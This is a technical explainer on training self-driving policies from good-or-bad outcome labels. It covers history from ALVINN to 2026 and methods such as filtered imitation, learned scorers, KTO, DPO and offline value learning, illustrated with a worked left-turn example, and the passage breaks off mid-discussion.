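# Training a driving controller from examples labelled good or bad

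## What does it mean to train a driving controller from labelled outcomes?

A self-driving car needs a rule that turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers can write that rule by hand or use machine learning to derive it from recorded driving. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the internal numbers of a model, usually a neural network, until the model's outputs fit the examples. The examples can carry several kinds of human guidance. One proposal keeps the guidance very simple by having people mark stretches of driving as good or bad. The system then learns to drive in a way that people would mark good.

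An example labelled bad might record a scene, an action and what followed. In this invented one, a car in a country that drives on the right makes an unprotected left turn across the oncoming lane, on a green light with no green arrow. The scene is a dry road at dusk, with a delivery van 60 metres away approaching at 50 km/h and nobody on the crossing. The car pulled out from a standstill and took about four seconds to clear the oncoming lane. The van's driver braked hard, there was no contact, and the car continued down the side street.

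An outcome label is a mark of good or bad that someone gives to a recorded stretch of driving. The other basic terms also refer to this record.

The policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps what the car senses to what it does. In the formal version used in *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a policy takes the current sensor readings, the car's position and speed, and a navigation instruction, and returns a plan for where the car goes next. The policy needs the instruction because the same view of a junction calls for different actions depending on whether the passenger wants to go left or straight on.

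The plan is usually a trajectory, meaning the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model running on production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that generates 32 trajectories at a time, each a sequence of 60 points covering six seconds, and selects one. It makes a new plan ten times a second, so the car drives only the first tenth of a second of each plan. A four-second left turn is therefore made up of the beginnings of about forty plans. The label "bad" applies to the whole turn, even though any one of those plans might have looked reasonable by itself.

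The controller carries out the policy by choosing steering, braking and acceleration. In many learned systems it is separate, fairly conventional software. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, that turning a planned trajectory into control signals takes an additional controller with its own model of the vehicle. A network can also produce steering commands directly, as early ones did, but it then becomes specialised to one car's dynamics. "Training a driving controller" is therefore a slightly loose phrase, because developers often train the policy and use a conventional controller to follow the trajectory it produces.

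### Written rules and end-to-end training

Engineered control software splits the job among modules. In the left turn, a perception module finds the van and estimates its distance and speed. A prediction module calculates that the van will take a little over four seconds to reach the point where the two paths cross. Because this is less than the minimum gap an engineer has chosen, say six seconds, the planning module makes the car wait, and the control module holds the brake. If the car pulls out anyway, someone can check the modules to find which one produced the wrong number. The perception module may well be a trained network, but people design and write the planning and control modules.

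Dividing the driving task into modules has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues point out that the modules are optimised for different targets (a high detection score for a detector, safety and comfort for a planner) and that errors compound from one module to the next. NVIDIA's engineers add that a hand-designed interface can drop information that a later step needed. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a highway bridge near their New Jersey office. They think handwritten rules could steer a car over the first part of the bridge but would probably fail 50 metres further on, where repeated patching of the surface has confused the visual cues. They concede that such rules have the advantage of being explainable in plain language.

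Developers train an end-to-end system as a whole, from sensor input to planned path or control command. Chen and colleagues define it as a "fully differentiable" program, meaning that the training procedure can calculate how a small change to any of the network's internal numbers, called weights, would alter the error in the final plan, and can then adjust all the weights together. Whatever gap the car accepts in front of an oncoming van depends on weights across the network, so no line of the program contains the six-second gap.

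End-to-end driving systems often have distinct parts, although the name suggests a single undivided network. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term overloaded. In its narrowest sense it covers a network that goes straight from camera image to steering angle, but many influential recent systems keep maps of the scene seen from above, lists of detected objects and even safety filters. They count as end-to-end because their developers train or couple those parts around the final driving behaviour. The model that Ren and colleagues work with has separate output branches for detecting objects, predicting their motion, mapping the road and planning. It is laid out much like the engineered pipeline and differs in where its planning rule came from.

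### Four things a person can supply

Training needs some signal about what good driving is, and people can provide it in at least four forms, which require quite different things of them.

A demonstration shows the system what to do. For the left turn, a driver waits for the van to pass and then goes, while the car records the steering and pedals. Training a policy to reproduce such records is called imitation learning. The driver has to drive well during the recording but doesn't have to judge or explain anything. When NVIDIA collected data for its first steering network, it asked its drivers to stay fully attentive but otherwise drive as they usually did.

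An outcome label is a judgement of something that has already happened. The person who gives it doesn't need to know how to do better, or even how to drive. But the label "bad" doesn't identify the gap to the van as the fault, or waiting as the remedy. Somebody also has to decide where to draw the line between good and bad. Sometimes a label is a by-product of another act. Ren and colleagues use takeovers, the moments when a human driver takes control from the system, and label every moment in the six seconds before a takeover as negative. If a supervising driver had grabbed the wheel halfway through the left turn, the approach and the pull-out would have been labelled bad without anyone having to rate them separately.

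A preference pair consists of two trajectories for one scene, with a mark saying which is better. Comparing is often easier than grading because the judge needs no absolute standard. The judge can prefer waiting to pulling out without deciding whether pulling out was unacceptable or merely rude. But if the car drove only one of the two trajectories, the judge must imagine how the van would have responded to the other. Ren and colleagues used unpaired marks for this reason, since their model's plans are never driven to the end.

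A reward is a number that measures how good a result was, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to increase that number by trying actions and observing the results. An engineer can write the reward as a formula, but the hard part is foreseeing what behaviour the formula will encourage. Chen and colleagues report that driving research tends to use simple rewards, based on progress and avoiding collisions, and that this simplicity may encourage risky behaviour.

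People can also assign the number directly, but this is laborious. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used trained raters to score trajectories for its public dataset of rare situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A labeller first watches a whole 20-second clip and finds when the critical event first becomes visible. Raters then choose three five-second trajectories from a set of usually fewer than twelve, including at least one that they think is appropriate. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses two for a safety violation, a legal violation or a late reaction, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. Waymo intended the ratings for testing, but at least one model on its leaderboard, Poutine, was later trained with the resulting score as a reward.

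On that scale, the invented left turn loses two points for the near miss and two more for failing to give way, if the law required it. That leaves a score of 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the lowest for a safe and feasible trajectory. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together, so whether this turn passes depends on the rater's discretion. With a plain good-or-bad label, the rater would have had to make that decision explicitly.

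### From ALVINN to 2026

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network with 29 internal units that received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser laser range image, and chose among 45 steering curvatures. This first version was trained on 1,200 artificial road scenes drawn by a program, with no examples of human driving. The correct answer for each scene was the curvature that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The trained network then steered the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Another Carnegie Mellon group had driven the same course about as accurately and twice as fast, using conventional image processing on a more powerful computer. Pomerleau argued that the network was quicker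 to develop, since it trained in half an hour once the scene generator existed, while the conventional system took many months of programming and tuning.

The next version learned by imitating a person. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau had someone drive the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the network learned to match the steering. Afterwards the van could drive itself at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed. With the conventional approach, a programmer would have had to decide which features of the road mattered, write detectors for them, and devise an algorithm to turn the detected features into a steering direction. The network did all of this from the recordings, though not always in the way one would want. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side, it learned to steer mainly by the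 ditch. When the van drove back the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other.

NVIDIA revived the approach with far more data. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network of about 250,000 adjustable numbers that turns images from a single front camera into steering commands. The team had collected about 72 hours of driving by March 2016. The human steering angle was the only training signal, but the network learned to respond to the outlines of roads without labels for them. On a typical drive in Monmouth County, New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time.

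That percentage leaves out lane changes and turns from one road to another. The team had kept only the recordings in which the driver stayed in lane, and adaptive cruise control set the speed. So the network could not have attempted the left turn that opened this section, and its success is weak evidence about decisions of that kind. By 2020 the successor system, which was also limited to lane keeping, averaged about 500 km of highway between takeovers.

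Alex Kendall co-founded Wayve in 2017 to build cars that drive by end-to-end learning. According to a July 2026 Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE, the method was an obscure experiment a decade earlier, but many developers, including Waymo, now use at least some aspects of it in combination with written rules.

Learned driving controllers have mostly been trained by copying human drivers. Ren and colleagues state that most end-to-end driving models begin with imitation of expert demonstrations, and Guan and colleagues find reinforcement learning less dominant than imitation in the field. The developers of the Carnegie Mellon van and the NVIDIA cars assumed that the person at the wheel was worth copying, and nobody labelled stretches of the driving good or bad. Outcome labels tend to be used later, in post-training, which is the further training of a model that can already drive, and even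 there they are seldom used alone. Ren and colleagues use 11,162 recorded takeover segments but label only the seconds before each takeover as negative. The uneventful driving and the human's own driving after the takeover still serve as demonstrations to match. The record of learned driving since ALVINN is therefore good evidence that a car can learn to drive by copying people, but much weaker evidence that it can learn from people's judgments of whether driving was good or bad.

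### Three claims

The idea that engineers could hand over records marked good or bad, and get a driver back, contains three claims. They can fail separately.

The first is that nobody needs to write a control law, a formula that turns the gap between where the car is and where it should be into a steering or pedal command. ALVINN shows why this needs care. Its network contained no such formula, but one produced the "correct" curvature for its artificial scenes. NVIDIA's team did something similar in 2016. To teach recovery from mistakes, they added images of the car off-centre or askew in its lane and paired each with a steering command, specified by people rather than recorded from a driver, that would bring the car back within two seconds. Where a policy outputs trajectories, a hand-written controller commonly still follows them. In all these cases, engineers removed the control law from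 the driving decision but kept one in the training data or in a later stage of the system.

The claim that good and bad labels suffice as human input is stronger than the claim about control laws. A system that only copies drivers may satisfy the claim about control laws, but it cannot support the claim about labels, because it learns from demonstrations of what to do, which labels do not provide. Labels might be enough to improve a car that already drives tolerably after learning by imitation, but far from enough to teach an untrained network. Evidence of improvement therefore does not show that labels can teach driving from scratch.

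The remaining claim is that moral judgement enters only through the labels. On this view, whoever marks the left turn bad has decided that the car may not save a few seconds by making a stranger brake hard, and the rest of the process is purely technical. Waymo's scoring scheme is a difficulty for this claim. It penalises one needless braking half as heavily as one safety violation, and someone chose that ratio for the raters' instructions before the raters scored any trajectories. If the instructions count as part of the labels, the example is consistent with the claim, but "the labels" then means much more than the marks that people put on recordings.

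## How does a system turn good and bad labels into a driving policy?

Labels, such as "bad" on a recorded left turn, change how a car drives only when a training procedure uses them to update the probabilities of the car's actions. Engineers can train the policy to copy only the driving labelled good, train a second model to predict the labels, use the labels to adjust the policy's probabilities directly, or estimate how each step of a drive affected the label the drive received.

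In the formulas for these routes, s is the scene, meaning everything the policy takes as input, and a is an action, which can be a steering command or a whole trajectory. A policy gives each possible action a probability, π(a | s), read as "the probability of a, given s". π_old is whatever drove before training, whether human drivers or a model already on the road, and π_new is the policy after training. P(good | s, a) is the probability that a record ends up marked good if the car takes action a in scene s.

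### Copying only the good records

Filtered imitation is ordinary imitation learning with the bad records thrown away. Training adjusts the network to minimise a quantity called the loss, which here is

loss = −(sum of log π_new(a | s) over every moment in the good records).

The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches 0. The loss is therefore large wherever the network assigns a low probability to something in a good record.

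Robotics researchers often repeat the procedure in rounds. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), each round runs the robot's current policy a fixed number of times, adds the runs that reached the goal to the training set, and trains the policy on that set. When records have a numerical return instead of a good or bad label, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes an equivalent method, which keeps the top k per cent and trains the policy to copy them.

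With enough data, the trained network reproduces the mix of actions found in the good records. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, relates that mix to the old policy:

π_new(a | s) = P(a | s, good) = π_old(a | s) × P(good | s, a) / P(good | s).

The denominator is the overall share of good records in that scene. It is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy is therefore proportional to the old policy times P(good | s, a).

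Invented numbers for the left turn illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that when a van is approaching, the recorded drivers wait 70% of the time and pull out 30% of the time, and that 95% of the waits but only 40% of the pull-outs are labelled good. Then 78.5% of all the records are good. Waiting makes up 0.7 × 0.95 / 0.785 of those, or about 85%, and pulling out about 15%. Filtering has halved the share of pull-outs but not eliminated them, because 40% were labelled good, some perhaps by luck. If the new policy then drives and people label the results in the same way, a second round reduces pull-outs to 7% and a third to 3%.

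*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that copying successes exactly can never lower the success rate, and shows how large the gain is. For a single decision, the relative improvement equals the variance of the success probabilities across the old policy's actions, divided by the square of their average. In the left-turn example this is 0.103, so the share of good outcomes rises by 10.3%, from 78.5% to 86.6%. The guarantee applies to a network that matches the good records perfectly, which a real network trained on limited data won't quite do.

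The same result explains why filtering sometimes achieves almost nothing. Russo describes two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which the old policy picks equally often. One round of filtering raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, a hundredth of the gain from always choosing the better option. Many driving choices are like this because most driving goes well. If two ways of passing a cyclist end well 99.9% and 99.0% of the time, and drivers use both equally, one round raises how often the policy picks the better one from 50% to only 50.2%, although the worse one goes wrong ten times as often.

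Filtering also cannot introduce an action that nobody took. If π_old(a | s) is zero, the product is zero, however good the action would have been.

### Asking for the action, given a good outcome

Engineers can get the same policy without deleting any records. They train one network on all the records, with the label as an additional input, so that it learns both P(a | s, good) and P(a | s, bad). On the road, they set that input to "good", and the network produces actions with probability P(a | s, good), which is the quantity in the Bayes formula above. For this reason, Russo treats the two methods as the same.

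Keeping the bad records is useful because they still contain information about roads, vehicles and ordinary steering. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), on learning the strategy game StarCraft II from recorded games, reports that filtering the games harms generalisation because fewer remain. Imitating all the games first and then fine-tuning on those by top players worked better than training on either set alone.

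Conditioning on the label also makes the strength of the effect adjustable. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, work with policies that start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. During training they hide the label 10% of the time, so that the network also learns the unlabelled mix. When the policy acts, the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the label set to "good" and one with the label hidden. The program takes the difference between them and multiplies it by a weight w before adding it to the unlabelled prediction. In the idealised case this gives

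π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) × P(good | s, a)^w,

where ∝ means "proportional to". With w = 1 this is filtered imitation. With w = 3 the left-turn policy pulls out 3% of the time, as it did after three rounds of filtering, but with no retraining and no new driving. Frans and colleagues found that performance improved as they raised the weight, up to a point where it broke down.

*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) uses the difference between a prediction conditioned on a good label and one conditioned on a bad label, so the bad records also help steer the action. Under certain assumptions about how labels depend on an action's quality, the resulting policy is the old policy multiplied by an exponential of that quality. Training with a scorer produces the same exponential form.

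### Training a scorer

A scorer is a separate network that receives a scene and a trajectory and returns one number. To connect the number with labels, engineers use the logistic or sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

P(good | s, a) = σ(score(s, a)).

The predicted probability of a good mark is σ(score), which is 50% for a score of 0, about 88% for a score of 2, and about 27% for a score of −1. For each labelled record, the training loss is −log σ(score) if the mark is good and −log(1 − σ(score)) if it is bad. The loss is large when a prediction is confident and wrong, and close to zero when it is confident and right.

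A scorer can also learn from preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual loss for language models, −log σ(score of the better − score of the worse). This loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score in a scene doesn't change it. Pairs alone therefore can't show whether both trajectories were acceptable or both were bad, whereas labels on single trajectories fix the zero point of the scores.

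Once trained, the scorer can rate trajectories that nobody has driven or labelled. The simplest way to use it is to generate several candidates and take the one with the highest score. This can happen in the car, but Ren and colleagues do it beforehand to improve the examples their model learns from. Their procedure starts from the takeover logs.

For each scene, they build a set of candidate trajectories. Some are the model's own 32 plans and randomly stretched versions of them. Others take the human driver's correction and shift it earlier in half-second steps, on the reasoning that people often intervene later than they should. The scorer then trains on two losses added together. One teaches it to give the highest score to the candidate closest to what the vehicle actually did, with a tenth of the normal weight in the six seconds before a takeover. The other applies only in those six seconds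 and lowers the score of the recorded trajectory relative to the alternatives:

loss = log(1 + e^(score of the recorded trajectory − typical score of the alternatives)).

The "typical score" is the logarithm of the average of e^score over the alternatives. Ren and colleagues describe this as unpaired learning, but the expression is algebraically the same as the pairwise loss above, with the alternatives as a group in place of the preferred trajectory. Using it therefore assumes that the alternatives, taken together, were better than what the car did before the driver took over. That is often reasonable, but not when the driver took over needlessly.

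In the last step, the highest-scoring candidate replaces the recorded trajectory as the training target, but only within the six-second window and only if it scores more than 0.1 higher. The driving model then learns to imitate the revised targets. The scorer runs only in the data centre, so the car needs no additional computing power.

### Reweighting three trajectories

Choosing the top candidate every time is an extreme use of the scores. A gentler method shifts probability towards high-scoring trajectories while keeping the policy close to what it was. Rafailov and colleagues state the usual objective as a trade-off, in which training should maximise

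average score − β × KL(π_new, π_old).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it is the average of log(π_new / π_old) over the actions that the new policy chooses, and it is zero when the policies are identical. The positive number β sets the price of straying. An exact solution exists:

π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) × e^(score(s, a) / β) / Z(s),

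where Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all the actions in the scene, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the policy has three candidates for the left turn. It can wait at the line, edge forward and stop short of the oncoming lane, or pull out. Their old probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the scorer gives them 2, 0.5 and −1. With β = 1, the calculation multiplies each probability by e^score:

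- Wait: 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48
- Edge forward: 0.5 × 1.65 = 0.82
- Pull out: 0.3 × 0.37 = 0.11

These add up to Z = 2.41, and dividing each by Z gives probabilities of about 0.61, 0.34 and 0.05. Waiting has gone from the least likely choice to the most likely, and pulling out has become rare. The table also shows the policies for other values of β and for filtered imitation, which multiplies the old probabilities by σ(score) instead of e^score.

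| Method | Wait | Edge forward | Pull out | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Filtered imitation, one round | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Reweighting, β = 3 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Reweighting, β = 1 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 1.35 |
| Reweighting, β = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 | under 0.01 | 1.82 |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

Reweighting by e^score already includes a penalty, with β = 1, for moving away from the original policy. Without a penalty, the best policy is to wait every time, which gives an average score of 2. With β = 1, the penalty for that policy is log(1/0.2), about 1.61, so its net score is 0.39. The reweighted policy has a lower average score, 1.35, but its penalty is only 0.47, so its net score is 0.88. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the original, in both its good and bad behavior.

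Accepting a lower score can make sense because the score is only an estimate. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the scorer is accurate and preserves some variety in its choices. If the scorer has overrated waiting, a policy that always waits is fully exposed to that error.

### Using the scorer as a reward

A real policy chooses among far more than three trajectories, too many to sum over when computing Z. Reinforcement learning approaches the same solution by sampling. The training procedure samples a trajectory from the policy, subtracts the penalty from the scorer's rating, and makes the trajectory more or less probable according to the result. Repeating this many times moves the policy towards the reweighted one.

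This is the whole task for a language model that writes one answer, but a car's action changes what it sees next. A policy trained only on single plans in recorded scenes therefore can't learn from the consequences of its own mistakes. To do that it has to drive, almost always in simulation. Guan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is most useful for this purpose, as a supplement to imitation.

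Simulated driving takes a lot of computation when the policy uses camera images, because every view must be rendered at every step. *OPTED* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with rendering computationally infeasible. It instead lets a teacher policy explore in a simulator that draws no images, then uses that teacher to correct the camera-based policy. This requires far fewer rendered scenes.

### Raising and lowering probabilities directly

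Training a scorer and then a policy requires fitting two models. A seemingly simpler method is to train the policy directly, raising the probability of each action labelled good and lowering the probability of each one labelled bad. Raising probabilities is harmless because they can't exceed 1, but the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Training can therefore keep improving its objective by lowering the probabilities of bad actions, which may ruin everything else the network has learned. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper about language models, describes catastrophic failure of this kind and notes that removing the bad examples prevents it, because the objective then has an upper limit. However, the policy then loses whatever it could have learned from those examples.

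Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, keeps the bad examples but limits their pull. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed it for language models that have only thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. They took its shape from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and that their response flattens as the gain or loss grows. In the notation used here, the loss is

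KTO loss = average over all records of (λ − v),

where v, the value of a record, depends on its mark:

- marked good: v = λ_good × σ(β × (r − z₀))
- marked bad: v = λ_bad × σ(β × (z₀ − r))

Here r is log(π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)), which is positive if training has made the recorded action more likely and negative if less likely. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the new policy and the old, which is the average of r over the actions the new policy would choose. The weight λ sets how much a record counts, and equals λ_good for records labelled good and λ_bad for those labelled bad. The parameter β controls how quickly the effect levels off.

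This example uses the policy from the β = 1 row of the table, with β and both weights again set to 1, and records that contain one pull-out marked bad. Before training, r and z₀ are both 0, so v is 0.5 and the loss on that record is 0.5. When the probability of pulling out has fallen from 0.30 to 0.05, r is about −1.88, z₀ is 0.47, and the loss is 0.09. Halving the probability again, with z₀ unchanged, would reduce the loss by only another 0.04. The incentive to keep lowering the probability therefore fades, which doesn't happen with the naive method.

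The reference point z₀ discourages the network from raising the probability of a good action through a crude change that shifts its behaviour everywhere. Such a change raises z₀ along with r, so the loss hardly improves. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the network must therefore learn what in particular made the action good. Removing z₀ lowered their model's results by about 4 points on each of two reasoning tests. Calculating z₀ properly would be slow, so they estimate it by pairing inputs with outputs that belong to other inputs in the same small batch, and they accept that the estimate is biased.

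Because of the levelling-off, a record that conflicts sharply with the current policy has almost no influence on training. This is useful if someone mislabelled the record, but harmful if it is a rare and difficult case that the policy must learn to handle.

The weights matter when one kind of label is scarce. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the good records count, in total, between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With one good record for every ten bad ones, λ_good would be between 10 and 15 and λ_bad would be 1. Driving logs usually have the opposite imbalance. With ten good records for every bad one, the rule gives each bad record about 7 to 10 times the weight of a good one. But the rule comes from tests on language tasks, and the same paper notes that bad records may deserve more weight where avoiding harm matters most, a condition that fits driving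 better than it fits writing helpful answers.

### When the labels come in pairs

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is the best-known method for preference pairs. Its loss is

DPO loss = −log σ(β × (r of the better action − r of the worse action)),

averaged over all pairs, with r defined as in KTO. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by turning the reweighting formula around. Solving that formula for the score gives

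score(s, a) = β × r + β × log Z(s).

The last term is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both actions in a scene, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This leaves the pairwise scorer loss, written entirely in terms of the policy. In the β = 1 row for the three trajectories, r is 1.12 for waiting and −1.88 for pulling out. The difference is 3, the same as the difference between their scores of 2 and −1. The policy's probabilities therefore contain the scores, and no separate scorer is necessary.

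A single labelled record has no partner to subtract, so log Z(s) stays in the formula. KTO compares the record with the policy's average behaviour instead, without recovering log Z(s). It can therefore learn from a single left turn with no counterpart.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into one good and one bad example and found that KTO, which learns from single labels, matched or beat DPO, which learns from pairs. They tested language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and on one of the two model families the difference was not significant. On a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO stayed ahead even after they discarded 90% of the good examples. They recommend KTO when the feedback is already binary, especially if it is unbalanced, and expect DPO to do better on pairs that contain few errors and contradictions. All of this evidence comes from text, where it is easy to write a second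 answer to the same question.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted KTO to trajectories in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*. Their model rates 256 candidate trajectories per scene and converts the ratings into probabilities. They keep the quarter closest to what the human driver did and divide these into good, bad and middling by a combined score. They compute z₀ from the middling group alone, because many of the 256 candidates are unsafe and would distort an average over all of them. They found they needed a second loss that trains the ratings directly, because preference training alone tends to be unstable. The labels come from a simulator's rules about collisions, leaving the road, comfort and progress, along with similarity to the human driver. No person judged the trajectories, so the work shows that the formula can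 be fitted to driving but doesn't test it on human labels.

A takeover can also supply a pair, if one counts the human's action as better than the one the car was about to take. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) does this, and applies the same pair to the next few positions the car would have reached without the intervention. If the driver steers left to avoid an obstacle, the policy learns to prefer steering left at each of those positions too. Extending the pair too far ahead is risky, because a correction that was right at the start may be wrong two seconds later. The method uses more than labels, because the preferred action in each pair is a human demonstration of what to do.

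### Passing a late outcome back to earlier steps

The methods described so far treat a record as a single choice or give every moment in it the same mark. But the cause of a bad outcome may come several steps earlier, so value learning estimates how good each step was. When it uses only recorded data, researchers call it offline reinforcement learning.

It estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in scene s. If a good mark counts as 1 and a bad mark as 0, then Q is the probability that the drive will end well from there. The Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, revises the estimate from one recorded step at a time:

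Q(s, a) ← reward + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ in the next scene s′).

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it equals the mark. The last step has no next scene, so the second term drops out. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant outcomes count for less, unless γ = 1, in which case they count in full.

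The left turn can be recorded in three steps: the car drives up to the junction and stops, pulls out, and keeps going while the van brakes. The mark at the end is bad. Suppose every estimate starts at 0.5 and γ = 1. Each pass through the record uses the estimates from the previous pass.

| | Drive up and stop | Pull out | Keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After one pass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
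| After two passes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After three passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bad mark moves back one step per pass. With only this record, the approach to the junction is eventually rated bad too, although nothing was wrong with it. In a second record, the driver makes the same approach, waits for the van, turns safely and earns a good mark, so waiting gets a value of 1. At the next update, the approach takes the highest value available at the junction, which is now 1 instead of 0, and only pulling out is still rated bad. Filtered imitation would have discarded the whole first record, including the approach.

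Some versions use the average value of the old policy's actions instead of the highest. If the recorded drivers waited at the junction half the time, that average is 0.5. An action's advantage is its value minus the average, which here is +0.5 for waiting and −0.5 for pulling out.

The earlier methods can turn these values into a policy. Frans and colleagues label an action good if its advantage is zero or more, and train a policy conditioned on the label. This in effect replaces one label per drive with one label per action. Another method multiplies the old policy's probabilities by e^(advantage / β). With β = 0.5, this moves the policy from an even split to waiting 88% of the time. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a related form of imitation that weights each recorded action in proportion to its advantage.

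A network that learns values only from logs also estimates values for actions that no driver took, such as accelerating hard to cut in front of the van. If one of those estimates is too high by accident, the rule of choosing the highest value selects that action, and the update carries the error back to earlier steps. A car that learned by driving would try the manoeuvre and discover the mistake, but a fixed set of logs doesn't show what would have happened. Frans and colleagues therefore describe keeping the new policy close to the recorded behaviour as critical.

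### What each route requires

In all of these methods, the labels select among driving behaviours that come from another source, usually human demonstrations. Filtered imitation and reweighting multiply the probabilities of an existing policy, and KTO and DPO measure changes relative to one. A scorer needs candidates to rate, and offline value learning can rely only on actions that appear in the logs. Reinforcement learning with new driving can produce behaviour that no record contains by randomly varying the policy's actions, but the policy then has to make its mistakes in a simulator or on a road.

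| Route | Records it needs | Form of the labels | New driving or logs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitation | Good only | Single | Logs for one round, new driving for more |
| Policy conditioned on the label | Good and bad | Single | Logs alone |
| Scorer that chooses among candidates | Good and bad | Single or pairs | Logs alone |
| Scorer as reward for reinforcement learning | Good and bad | Single or pairs | New driving, usually simulated |
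| KTO | Good and bad | Single | Logs alone |
| DPO | A better and a worse action for each scene | Pairs | Logs alone, if they contain pairs |
| Offline value learning | Good and bad | Single, at the end of a drive | Logs alone |

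## How much can a good-or-bad label teach?

Suppose a car has two ways of making the same left turn. The risky way ends in a crash 5% of the time and the safe way 0.1% of the time. The risky turn is fifty times as dangerous, yet 95% of the records of it carry a good mark, because nothing happened. If the recorded drivers used both turns equally often and the system copies only the good records, the new policy takes the risky turn with probability

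0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 48.7%.

Each further round of driving and labelling multiplies the odds of the risky turn by 0.95 / 0.999, or about 0.951. At that rate, it takes 92 rounds to bring the probability of the risky turn down to 1%.

Comparing crash rates directly is much quicker. After 80 attempts at each turn, we would expect four crashes from the risky turn and 0.08 from the safe one, and the risky turn will have had more crashes about 98% of the time. An engineer with those counts could drop the risky turn at once. This assumes that all 160 attempts are comparable. Real turns differ in light, traffic and speed, so a network has to generalise from turns that are only roughly alike.

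### When a bad decision ends well

Filtering at least moves the two-turn policy in the right direction. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with a worse result. A recorded player chooses equally often among three actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it loses 2.5 on average. The third also loses on average and never pays exactly 1. Of the records in which the player won 1, a third are lucky gambles. A policy trained to copy those records therefore gambles a third of the time and loses 0.17 per game on average, although the first action would have earned it 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the proportion of lucky gambles among the wins stays the same.

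This is consistent with Russo's proof that copying successes exactly never lowers the success rate, since the chance of winning 1 rises from 50% to 83%. The problem is the size of the losses in the other 17%, which a two-valued label doesn't record. Driving labels omit the same information if a scraped bumper and a dead pedestrian each count as one bad mark. Grades of severity would add it, but people would then be supplying a scale of harm as well as a good-or-bad label.

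Russo attributes such failures to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the designers want. In his example, 99 of 100 options swing between very good and very bad results and average 0.5, while one reliably gives about 0.9. Copying only results above a fairly high cut-off finds the reliable option faster than using labels that match what the designers want. But if the cut-off is too high, this method favours the volatile options, because they occasionally produce extreme results, and the policy ends up worse than before. A developer who kept only the fastest crash-free turns would run the same risk.

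Paster and colleagues' remedy is to group records by what the player did, ignoring chance events, and to give every record its group's average result. In a simplified version of the tile puzzle 2048, this raised the win rate from 57% to 81%. The ordinary method did about as well with 5% of the data as with all five million frames. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that the grouping ignores randomness in the rewards themselves and can merge two different behaviours that happen to have the same average. Their method gives the policy a summary of how each record continued, and trains that summary to exclude anything that depended on chance.

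Both remedies require a model of what could have happened by chance. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may fail where a network can't learn a reasonably good model. For the left turn, the model would have to predict how often a van driver fails to brake in time, which is about as hard as the original problem.

### When almost every record is good

Most driving ends well, so most labels are the same. If a share p of the records is bad, the average information in a label is

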